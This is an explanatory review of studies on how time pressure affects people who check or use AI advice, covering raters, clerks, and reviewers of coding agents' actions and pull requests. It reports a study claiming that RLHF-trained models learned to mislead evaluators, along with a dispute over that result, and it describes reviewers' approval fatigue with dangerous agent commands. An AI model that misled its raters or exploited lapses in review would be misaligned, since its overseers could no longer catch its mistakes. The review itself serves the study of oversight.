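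In the vehicle task, the natural way to measure a mistake is by how much worse the chosen vehicle is than the best one. The wrong vehicle might arrive a minute late or be far easier for an enemy to spot, and researchers could calculate the difference from the scores and weights they already use. They could also make some mistakes more expensive. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* reports a similar task in which the financial stakes varied between decisions. When the stakes were high, people were more likely to check the advice and to reject it when it was wrong. Adding a time limit to this design would show whether they still do so when hurried.

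Salatino and colleagues studied the most serious decisions, but they did not measure harm either. Their 36 military cadets and officers had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks, some of which put civilians at risk. They expected time pressure to increase reliance on the AI's recommendations. They report no effect of the time limit on how often participants attacked, and they do not report how often participants followed wrong recommendations. Participants did feel slightly less responsible when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 73.3 with 15 seconds and 70.8 with 4. Salatino and colleagues suggest that this fits with over-reliance, but people can feel less responsible for a rushed decision without deferring to the AI.

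## Service workers with a queue: dividing limited time between checking and following

In the face-matching experiment, each pair of photographs had its own viewing limit, so participants couldn't use time saved on an easy pair for a hard one. But someone serving a line of customers can decide quickly on one customer to leave more time for the next, or to keep the line short. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, tested how people in this position use an algorithm's advice. A heavy workload made them follow the advice more often but didn't always make them faster.

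### Recommending jokes to a growing line

Roughly 400 people did a simulated service job in which every customer wanted a joke. Participants saw each customer's ratings of four jokes, on a scale from −10 to 10, and recommended one of eight others. Some participants got advice from a superior algorithm, some from an inferior one, and some got no advice. The load, meaning how fast customers arrived, also varied.

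According to Snyder and colleagues' instructions for the high-load version with the superior algorithm, customers arrived at random, one every eight seconds on average, in each of five five-minute rounds. A column of yellow circles showed who was waiting. Participants earned more when customers liked the joke and when they got it soon after arriving, and earned nothing for customers still in line at the end of a round. To see the algorithm's choice, participants clicked a button that also selected that joke. They could then submit it or pick another.

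A line makes slow decisions expensive, because everyone behind the current customer waits too. Suppose customers keep arriving at this rate for a long time. If each one takes exactly six seconds to serve, the average customer leaves after 15 seconds, nine of them spent in line. If each takes seven seconds, the average rises to 31.5. Above eight seconds, the line never stops growing. (Five-minute rounds are too short to reach these averages, but an extra second still costs much more than a second.)

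Both the superior algorithm and the high load made participants more willing to use the advice. Compared with participants who had no algorithm, those with the superior algorithm made better recommendations and those with the inferior one made slightly worse recommendations. Some of the latter group therefore probably took advice that was worse than what they would have chosen themselves.

It is unclear how often this happened, because participants didn't have to choose a joke before they looked at the algorithm's. The size of the mistakes would be easier to study here than in face matching, since replacing a joke the customer would rate 6 with one they would rate −4 is a much bigger mistake than replacing it with one they would rate 5. But an average rating doesn't show whether participants made a few large mistakes or many small ones.

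### Following advice without saving time

Participants with an algorithm served customers faster than those without one only when the algorithm was superior and the load was high. In the other conditions, they were no faster, although they would have earned more by speeding up. The University of Michigan's article about the study, *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, describes this as an aversion to using the algorithm's recommendations to make fast decisions.

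This is because people decide how long to think about advice as well as whether to follow it. A participant can read the customer's ratings, form a preference, click to see what the algorithm prefers, compare the two and then accept the algorithm's choice. This may improve the recommendation, but it takes at least as long as working alone, because advice saves time only when people skip some of their own work.

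Participants with the superior algorithm and a high load skipped some of the checking. When they used the advice, they served customers faster than advice users in other conditions, especially in later rounds, when they increasingly defaulted to the algorithm's choice. They may have learned that the algorithm was good, as Rice's students seem to have done with their aid.

When an organisation employs overseers to catch mistakes, the time they take before accepting advice may be a real check. It is wasted if they nearly always accept the advice anyway. Acceptance rates and handling times can't distinguish the two cases, so the organisation would have to look at what happens when the advice is wrong.

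### A model in which attention has a price

A sensible person with too little time has to decide which cases deserve attention. In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt model this choice with rational inattention, a theory in which attention takes effort and people use only as much of it as is worthwhile to them.

In their model, a person accepts or rejects cases that are either good or bad. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The person starts with a belief μ, the probability that the case is good, and can reduce their uncertainty at a price of λ per unit. Time pressure can be represented as a higher λ. The person pays attention only if μ lies between two thresholds:

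Lower threshold = 1 / (e^(1/λ) + 1)

Upper threshold = e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1)

The person rejects the case without looking if their starting belief μ is below the lower threshold, and accepts it without looking if μ is above the upper one. In between, they give the case just enough attention to be right with a probability equal to the upper threshold, whatever the value of μ. The attention this takes equals λ × [H(μ) − H(upper threshold)], where H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x) measures uncertainty.

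The machine checks part of each case without using any of the person's time, and it is always right about that part. If it finds a fault, the case is certainly bad. If it finds none, the case may still be bad for a reason the machine can't check, but the person's belief that it is good rises from μ to a higher value, μ⁺.

Suppose a clerk has 1,000 suspicious invoices, of which 200 are genuine, so μ is 0.2. An unhurried clerk has a λ of 0.455, which puts the thresholds at 10% and 90%. A hurried clerk has a λ of 0.721, which puts them at 20% and 80%. The machine checks the suppliers' bank details and exposes 600 of the 800 frauds. Half of the 400 invoices that pass are genuine, so μ⁺ is 0.5. The formulas give the results below, with the cost of attention in the same units as the value of a right decision.

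| Clerk | Frauds approved | Genuine invoices rejected | Cost of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried, without the machine | 12.5 | 87.5 | 80 |
| Unhurried, with the machine | 20 | 20 | 67 |
| Hurried, without the machine | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Hurried, with the machine | 40 | 40 | 56 |

The machine more than halves the total number of errors for both clerks, yet both approve more frauds. Without the machine, the clerk is suspicious of every invoice, so most mistakes are rejections of genuine ones. An invoice that has passed the machine's check seems more likely to be genuine, so the clerk is more often willing to approve it when unsure. Boyacı and colleagues prove that in their model the machine never reduces overall accuracy and never makes people reject more good cases, but it always makes them accept more bad ones if they would pay some attention both with and without it.

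The machine also reduces the unhurried clerk's effort but increases the hurried clerk's. Without the machine, a hurried clerk rejects every invoice unread, because four out of five are fraudulent and that is accurate enough. The machine removes the easy cases and leaves 400 invoices that are as likely to be genuine as fraudulent, which are worth checking even in a hurry. Here, the machine starts to increase effort once the clerk is so hurried that they would settle for less than about 88% accuracy. This can happen only if the clerk is less certain about an invoice after the machine passes it, as when the believed chance that it is genuine rises from 20% to 50%.

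An organisation that introduces such a machine to relieve hurried staff may therefore make their work harder. If it also gives them more cases because the machine has dealt with the easy ones, their time becomes even scarcer. When clerks have the machine, hurrying them doubles the number of frauds they approve, from 20 to 40.

The mix of errors changes if one kind is more harmful, and an appendix to the paper gives formulas for this case. If approving a fraud is three times as harmful as rejecting a genuine invoice, the hurried clerk with the machine approves fewer than 2 frauds instead of 40, but rejects about 65 genuine invoices instead of 40. People who know which mistakes do more harm should thus respond to time pressure by making more of the less harmful ones.

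The machine in this model fails to flag some problems but never gives wrong advice, so the approved frauds are omission errors and the model can't predict how often people give up a correct judgement. The model also assumes that people divide their attention optimally, whereas the participants who recommended jokes would have earned more by working faster.

### More time for doubtful cases

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested whether extra time helps people reject wrong advice. In their first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and couldn't move on early. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate, then reversed eight of its correct predictions to create mistakes that participants should have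 been able to spot.

Participants accepted these reversed predictions 52% of the time under the shortest limit, 10 seconds, and 33% of the time under the longest, 25 seconds. The trend was statistically significant, though the 95% interval for its slope ran from almost zero to nearly twice the estimate. Participants may have needed the extra time to overcome the influence of the AI's answer, as Rastogi and colleagues suggest, or just to work out their own. Nobody made the same predictions in 10 seconds without the AI, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

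Extra time did little to help participants catch the AI's natural mistakes. Based on the published accuracy, about seven of the 28 unaltered predictions were wrong, but participants disagreed with only about 10% of the 28 at every time limit. Even if all those disagreements were justified, participants must have accepted more than half of the natural mistakes. More time helps people only if they know something the AI has missed.

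In the second experiment, the 479 participants had that knowledge, because they saw all ten facts while the AI saw only seven. The researchers then tested a rule for dividing a fixed amount of time, which gave 25 seconds to predictions the AI was unsure of and 10 seconds to the rest. They had proved that this division is best if extra time improves accuracy when the AI is unsure and reduces it when the AI is confident. Extra time can reduce accuracy because people may use it to find reasons to reject good advice.

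| Group | Average time per case | Right overall | Right when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Same time for every case | 17.5 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Long and short times assigned at random | 17.5 seconds | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| More time for doubtful cases | 17.5 seconds | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| More time for doubtful cases, with the AI's confidence shown | 17.5 seconds | 61.9% | 43.8% |

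Giving participants more time on doubtful cases barely helped by itself. It helped more when they also saw a label showing whether the AI's confidence was low or high. But no group saw the label without the change in timing, so the label may explain most of the improvement.

On the doubtful cases that the AI got wrong, people who had no AI were right 61.8% of the time. People who had the same 25 seconds but saw the wrong advice were right only 37.5% of the time. If the two groups were equally able, wrong advice made people lose about 39% of the right answers they would otherwise have given. Showing the AI's confidence reduced that loss to about 29%. So people still often deferred to wrong advice even when they had enough time to do the task alone.

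Overall accuracy hardly changed because the gains on doubtful cases were small and the rule made participants less likely to agree with the AI's confident predictions. Participants who got more time for doubtful cases, but no explanation, agreed with those predictions 84% of the time, compared with 88% in the groups without this rule. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the AI seemed less accurate than it was because participants spent long periods only on its worst predictions.

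### Dividing time by doubt or by stakes

Rastogi's rule sends time to the cases where the aid is most likely to be wrong, which would be right if every mistake did the same harm. When the stakes vary, the value of a check is better measured as:

Value of checking = P(advice wrong) × fall in the chance of accepting wrong advice × loss avoided

Suppose a clerk has 100 doubtful invoices, of which 30 have wrong advice that would cost 500 each if accepted, and 100 apparently safe ones, of which 5 have wrong advice that would cost 6,000 each. The clerk accepts 80% of wrong advice at a glance and 40% after a proper check, but has time to check only one group. Checking the doubtful invoices leaves 16 accepted mistakes and a loss of 30,000, while checking the apparently safe ones leaves 26 accepted mistakes but a loss of 24,000.

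Dividing time by doubt alone can therefore produce fewer but larger mistakes, even if nobody's judgement gets worse.

The rule also depends on how well the system's confidence predicts its errors. In Rastogi's second experiment, the AI was wrong on six of the 20 high-confidence cases that got the short limit. Rastogi and colleagues recommend keeping a minimum time for every case because a system's confidence may be unreliable. A high-stakes case probably needs a longer minimum, whatever the system's confidence.

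### Whether the deadline comes before or after the advice

A reviewer may be short of time to study the case, to consider the advice, or both. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied the time for each separately in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants studied a problem, gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final decision.

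The effect of having less time to study the problem depended on the task, and it did not consistently increase reliance on the AI. Participants were less likely to follow the AI when they had less time for the final decision. They generally stuck to their first answers, so a deadline at this point probably favoured the answer they already had. Such a deadline may stop people from following some bad advice, but it can also stop them from taking good advice.

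When people see the advice first, accepting it is the easiest way to meet a deadline. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, presented at a conference in March 2024, compared showing the advice first with showing it later. Participants played doctors who used a set of logical rules to pick the best medicine for each of a series of sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

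In the larger of two experiments, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Those under time pressure saw one clock for the whole session and another that counted down a recommended 60 seconds per alien. The second clock turned red at zero and kept counting, but nothing happened if people ignored it. Under time pressure, over-reliance, measured as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people accepted, rose from 41% to 59% when the advice came first and from 36% to 44% when it came after they had given a first answer.

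Accuracy fell little despite the increase in over-reliance. When the advice came first, the average score dropped from 0.77 to 0.74, on a scale where the best medicine earned 1 and a second-best one 0.5. If time pressure had made people swap the best medicine for a wrong one in all the extra cases, the score would have fallen by about 0.07, or by about 0.04 if they had swapped it for a second-best one. The small decline suggests that many of the extra acceptances were of second-best medicines, which people could easily verify as adequate, or came from people who would have answered wrongly anyway. Over-reliance seems to have become more frequent but not more severe, though the decline is too imprecise to be sure.

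Seeing the advice first was also faster. Hurried participants averaged 41 seconds per alien, compared with 55 when they had to answer first. At those speeds, in 20 minutes they would treat about 29 aliens instead of 22. If untreated patients get worse while they wait, the faster method could do less harm overall, even with more over-reliance.

The smaller experiment, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. It found no significant increase in over-reliance when the advice came first. However, participants kept up their faster pace after the clocks disappeared, which made the two kinds of block hard to compare. Reviewers who are rushed during a busy month may also keep working the same way after the backlog is gone.

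*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (October 2024) tested time limits and financial incentives together with different explanations of the AI's advice. Some combinations improved people's use of the advice and others made it worse. The study of joke recommendations then added a workload that builds up while people think, which none of these earlier experiments had.

### People who habitually over-rely

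The alien experiments also found that participants who accepted more bad recommendations than most in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half, with or without time pressure. Standard personality questions predicted this over-reliance only weakly, so an organisation would have to watch how people respond to known mistakes to identify those prone to it.

The researchers split participants at the middle of the range of reliance on bad advice. Those who relied on it less did better than both the AI alone and people without AI. Under time pressure, those who relied on it more did better than people without AI but not significantly better than the AI alone, so their review added little. The comparison is partly circular, since accepting bad advice lowers a person's score. But the researchers found much the same pattern when they sorted people by the first half of the session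 and compared them on the second.

Having to answer before seeing the advice seemed to help people who over-relied on it. Among hurried participants who received a mixture of formats, over-reliers were right on about 70% of the hard puzzles when they had to answer first, compared with 55% when the advice came first. The others did about as well either way and were faster with the advice first. Asking only over-reliers to answer first would therefore take less time than slowing everyone down on every case. The analysis was exploratory and the groups were small, so an organisation should test the idea on its own staff before building a system around it.

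### Whether a queue gives overseers more choice

If an overseer has 20 minutes for 40 cases, a fixed countdown on each case allows 30 seconds per case. With a queue, the overseer can spend 10 seconds on each of 30 easy cases and 90 seconds on each of the other 10. If the hard cases take more than a minute to check, only the queue allows a proper check. Someone approving an AI agent's actions from a backlog can, in principle, divide their time the same way.

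To divide limited time well between checking and following, an overseer has to recognise which cases need attention before spending much time on them. This is hard because wrong advice often looks ordinary, and the most readily available sign of which cases to check is the system's own confidence. We can't tell from the joke experiment whether people can make this choice well, because pleasing each customer was worth the same amount. Participants could use the time they saved to shorten the line, but they had no especially dangerous case to spend it on.

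A longer line also limits the overseer's choice between checking and following the advice. If five people are waiting, spending 30 more seconds on the current case adds three minutes of total waiting, including the person being served. If nobody is waiting, it adds only 30 seconds. An overseer who takes these delays seriously will check a case thoroughly on a quiet morning and glance at an identical one on a busy afternoon, although a mistake would do the same harm at either time. A countdown at least keeps the time for each case from shrinking when the office is busy.

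A separate queue for high-stakes cases would protect some time for them without slowing everything else. Reviewers would need to know why a case was in that queue, because Rastogi's participants made little use of extra time when nobody explained why they had it.

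## Language-model output judged or used within a time limit

Recommending a joke or approving an invoice takes a single decision, but a language model's answer can be hundreds of words long and contain many claims, some right and some wrong.

Time pressure can affect people who oversee a language model's answers differently from people who use them to get work done. Relying on a good model may help a hurried user produce better work, but it will cause a hurried overseer to miss more of the model's mistakes.

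### How raters' mistakes enter training

Some overseers judge a model's answers to help train it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of the model's answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Developers want correct answers, but this process rewards answers that raters are likely to approve, so if raters regularly approve a certain kind of mistake, training can make that mistake more common. This can affect everyone who uses the model, whereas an error that a physician misses in a visit note affects one patient.

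Raters may have to work within a time limit. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a newspaper report about people who rate answers from Google's Gemini models. One rater's limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, although she still had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more. Reading 500 words takes about two minutes, so almost all the lost time must have come from checking. If a task had one response with 20 checkable claims, her time to check each claim would have fallen from 84 seconds to 39.

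*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early experiment that measured how often people misjudge answers under such time limits. It tested small models that are now long out of date. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after reading the model's choice and its argument. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The evaluators judged output that the models produced before and after RLHF.

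| Task | Judgements wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The time limits never varied, so the experiment shows how often people err when time is limited but can't show whether less time makes them err more. Three minutes was short for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,750 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read. The evaluators used the full three minutes. A second group given 20 minutes would have shown how many of the errors were due to the time limit.

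The rise after training is also in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that much of the result may come from major bugs in the training. When they corrected one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims, though they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. In the LessWrong discussion *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, one commenter reports that Wen defends the set-up as realistic, but the commenter disagrees. The evaluators misjudged 31% to 43% of outputs before RLHF began, which bugs in the training would not explain.

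### Wrong answers from a chatbot, with and without a clock

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 485 people seven puzzles that each had a tempting but wrong answer. About half of the participants had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had no time limit. On six of the puzzles, participants could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

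| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the puzzle without a chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Consulted the chatbot when they could | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed right advice after consulting it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice after consulting it | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Regular chatbot users right when it was set to be wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

The time limit clearly made people worse at the puzzles, but they did not follow wrong advice more often. If anything, they became less likely to follow right advice, though Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the limit's effect on following advice depended on whether the advice was right.

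Timeouts may hide some of the effect of time pressure. Consulting a chatbot takes time, and Shaw and Nave scored puzzles that people didn't finish in time as wrong. If they also counted these as cases of not following the advice, timeouts alone would have lowered the rates of following both right and wrong advice. If timeouts explain the whole drop in following right advice, about 16% of consultations under the time limit ended in a timeout. If the share was the same when the chatbot was wrong, people who finished would have followed its wrong advice about 86% of the time, compared with 74.6% without a limit.

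These rates are also per consultation, not per opportunity, and many people would have given the tempting answer without the chatbot. We can estimate a rough rate per opportunity by comparing the accuracy of regular users, who consulted the chatbot at least twice, with everyone's accuracy without it. With no time limit, accuracy was 46.9% without the chatbot and 20.4% with a faulty one, a loss of about 57% of the right answers. With a 30-second limit, it was 32.6% and 12.1%, a loss of about 63%. The difference between the two losses is small, and regular users may have been worse at the puzzles to begin with.

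Money and feedback had a larger effect than the time limit. In another experiment by Shaw and Nave, without a time limit, some participants earned a small bonus for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice in 42.3% of the cases where they had asked for it, compared with 20.0% for participants without the bonus or feedback. A similar bonus would be easy to offer in real reviewing, but immediate feedback would be harder to give because usually nobody knows the right answer at that point.

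The puzzles can't tell us about severity, since every wrong answer counted the same.

### Using a model to get work done

In longer tasks, time pressure also changes how much of the work people hand over to a language model. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to act as city councillors. A company that had contaminated the water was offering to address the damage if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had to accept or reject the offer and justify their decision in an essay, using seven documents that differed in relevance and trustworthiness.

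Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. People in a pilot without a limit had taken 20 minutes on average, so the 10-minute limit was a constraint. Participants could use a chatbot, which had access to the documents, for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on a source's trustworthiness, and lost a point for each fabrication, repetition or writing error. Participants also took tests of how well they remembered, understood and evaluated the documents.

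| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

The effect of the chatbot depended on how much time people had (interaction F(3, 381) = 6.39, p < 0.001). With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it late, but not significantly better than those who never had it. With 30 minutes, the order reversed, but none of the differences in essay score was significant.

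The benefit of extra time is clearer. Another 20 minutes added 3 to 4 points for people who began alone, but only about 0.7 to 1.2 for people who began with the chatbot. The chatbot group included hardly any more arguments of their own when they had longer. They also went back to the documents less while writing.

Zhi and colleagues tested people using a model rather than overseeing one. They planted no mistakes in the chatbot's answers and never found it misrepresenting a document in their own checks, so we can't tell from the essay scores whether hurried people accept more errors. The memory test gives an indirect reason for concern, because someone who remembers less of the sources has less to check an answer against. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout scored 2.03 for recalling the main ideas of the seven documents, compared with 2.99 for people without it. With 10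 minutes, however, all groups remembered similarly little.

*Offloading Score* (May 2026) measures the handing over of work more directly. Forty freelance developers built small web applications, such as a timer that reminds people to take breaks, using any AI tools they liked. Twenty had one hour and twenty had four. The researchers recorded their screens, turned the recordings into lists of steps, and had a language model replace each AI-assisted step with the steps a person would have needed without AI. The score is the share of steps saved:

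Offloading score = (steps without AI − actual steps) / steps without AI

A developer who took 120 steps to do work that would otherwise have taken 200 would score 0.4. The average score was 0.451 with a one-hour limit and 0.308 with a four-hour limit (p = 0.018). The correlation between the time limit and the score was 0.37, so the limit accounts for about 14% of the variation between developers. A rough 95% interval for the difference, calculated from these figures, is 0.03 to 0.26, so the effect could be very small or almost twice as large as observed.

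Developers given one hour used AI about as often as those given four, with both groups averaging 17 or 18 AI-assisted steps. Judging from the group averages, each of these steps replaced roughly eight steps of human work in the one-hour group and five in the four-hour group, so the hurried developers seem to have handed over larger pieces at a time. They also reused the output directly in 25.6% of their interactions with AI, compared with 11.9% for the four-hour group.

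This is weaker evidence about time pressure than it looks, because the researchers tested their measure by assuming that time pressure increases reliance. The result can confirm that assumption only if there are other reasons to trust the score. Some other evidence does support the score. For example, developers rated more than 85% of a sample of the reconstructed steps at least 3 out of 5 for plausibility. But a simpler measure, the share of code that the researchers traced to AI, did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.072).

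The score also doesn't measure whether anyone accepted a mistake. Handing more work to AI would make oversight harder if developers then understood their own programs less, but the correlation between the score and a test of understanding was only −0.145. It strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers excluded the roughly 30% of developers who had both fairly high scores and good understanding, though removing the people who fit a pattern worst will always make it look stronger. Some of the excluded developers had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described planning back and forth with the model, which may be why they understood the result.

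### When a reviewer accepts part of a long answer

In both experiments, people could accept part of the output. Few of Zhi and colleagues' participants pasted text from the chatbot, but most of those with access to it wrote sentences that overlapped with its wording. People who had it throughout the 30 minutes saw an average of 6.7 valid arguments in its answers, yet their essays contained only 4.4 arguments in total. *Offloading Score* points out that measures based on accepting or rejecting an output don't work for this kind of task.

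An overseer who accepts only part of an output can miss several errors of very different importance in a single review. Suppose a model summarises a contract in 20 claims, four of which are wrong. If missed, three of the errors would cost 100 each, and the fourth, about who is liable for damage, would cost 2,000. Checking a wrong claim always exposes the error, but the reviewer has time to check only some of the claims. The table gives average results for the two reviewers who choose claims at random, and one possible result for each of the others.

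| Reviewer | Claims checked | Errors missed | Total loss | Loss per missed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried, chooses at random | 15 | 1 | 575 | 575 |
| Hurried, chooses at random | 8 | 2.4 | 1,380 | 575 |
| Hurried, starts with the easiest | 8 | 2 | 2,100 | 1,050 |
| Hurried, starts with the most important | 8 | 3 | 300 | 100 |

The reviewer who starts with names and dates because they are quick to check misses twice as many errors as the unhurried reviewer, and those errors are on average nearly twice as harmful. The reviewer who starts with liability misses the most errors but does the least harm. If all four reviewers correct the errors they found and then approve the summary, a study that scored whole answers as accepted or rejected would record one wrong approval for each reviewer.

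Small lapses also add up over a long output. If a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each of four errors, independently, the chance of missing at least one is 34%. If time pressure lowers the chance of catching each error to 75%, the chance of missing at least one doubles to 68%.

Errors in an answer may not be independent, because later parts often rest on earlier ones. A hurried reviewer might correct a wrong date in a summary but leave the conclusion the model drew from it, that a deadline has passed. The corrected summary then looks more trustworthy, although its most important mistake remains. Checking each claim in the summary also won't reveal a clause that it leaves out.

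As with the AI scribe's notes, wrong deferrals are hard to count because the reviewer has no earlier opinion on most of the 20 claims. Researchers could instead give a comparison group the contract without the summary and ask about the same points, to learn how often people get them right unaided. They would then plant errors of known severity in the summary, vary the time limit, and record which errors remain after review. The same method would work for code written by an AI agent, where the reviewer may have far more than 20 claims to check.

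Raters whose verdicts are used in training face the same problem when they give a long response a single score, because that score rewards the errors they missed along with everything that was right. Wen and colleagues suggest studying whether more detailed feedback would be more reliable than one verdict on the whole output. A rater with 15 minutes could mark only the claims they had checked, so that developers would not have to treat unchecked claims as approved.

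## Approving the actions and code of AI agents

Coding agents, which write and run software for their users, often pause for approval because a command takes effect as soon as the user approves it, and some commands can't be reversed. The agent shows the proposed command or file change in a permission prompt, and the user approves or rejects it. A busy user may answer hundreds of these prompts in a day. When the work is finished, the agent may also submit its code as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone reviews before they become part of the project.

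Code review can't replace approval prompts, because an agent can read a password file or delete a database without leaving any trace in the finished code. Yet many developers who review code carefully approve some actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which is not significantly different.

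### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people review permission prompts. Claude Code is the company's coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, in an environment set up for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

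The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. An AI classifier that decides whether to block each action stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. Using both would have stopped 943, only 6 more than the classifier alone. The testers were also worse at catching the commands the classifier missed, rejecting only 5% of them compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

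Anthropic mentions no time limit and nobody varied how long the testers had, so the test is not evidence about deadlines, though the testers may have wanted to finish quickly. They also had little to lose in a test environment, and a developer whose own database was at risk might have read more carefully. Anthropic was also making the case for its own classifier. These factors probably don't account for a gap of 800 to 6, but they are a reason not to assume that people in other settings catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

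People did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions it proposed, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions, although they averaged only eight seconds per decision.

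The prompts in Yan's experiment described each action in plain language, which is easier to judge than a shell command. Participants also soon had reason to be suspicious, because 39% of the actions were unrequested. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, could see dozens of harmless prompts before a harmful one.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate alone doesn't show it, because most of the commands are probably safe. If 10 of 1,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the prompts. A reviewer who approved 97% would reject 30 commands, which could include all 10 dangerous ones or none.

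Anthropic also compares the prompts with plans, which the agent can present for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, so they don't approve everything put in front of them. However, users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, which is rarely a reason to reject an individual request, such as one to run a test. Planting a dangerous command among the prompts provides better evidence because the researchers know that users should reject it.

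Approval rates also leave out the actions that nobody reviews. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt gave too little information, such as a script's name but not what it would do. More time would help with such a prompt only if the user opened the script.

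### Code reviewers who approve more and comment less

Reviewers of agents' pull requests also seem to approve more as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such requests on GitHub. The reviews covered seven months of 2025, when agents were much less capable than they are now. From the first tenth of the reviewers' experience to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

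Meanwhile, the median time to review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. This time was measured from when the agent opened the pull request, so it includes the wait before the reviewer began to read, and the increase doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers became more careful. Suppose a reviewer at first spends 20 minutes on a request that has waited for three and a half hours, and later spends 10 minutes on one that has waited for more than 13. The recorded time would more than triple even though the reviewer spent half as long inspecting the request.

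The study does not directly measure inspection time. Comments are a better guide to effort than the time to review, but a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to comment on. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.556), which Yu and colleagues interpret as declining effort. However, reviewers who stayed just as careful would produce a similar correlation if the code were getting better.

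Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers may have learned that the agents were reliable, a growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval, or approving may have become a habit. They find that habit under a growing workload best fits their results. Reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient, since approval of pull requests written by people in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The agents' pull requests were not getting smaller either. Approval also tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is some evidence that better code was not the whole explanation.

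However, developers updated all of the main agents during those months, and the study didn't measure the quality of the agents' code. Without knowing how many bugs reviewers let through, we can't tell whether the extra approvals were mistakes.

### Habituation, workload and deadlines

People who answer many similar prompts may stop paying close attention to them, a problem researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while a classifier's blocking rate stayed the same.

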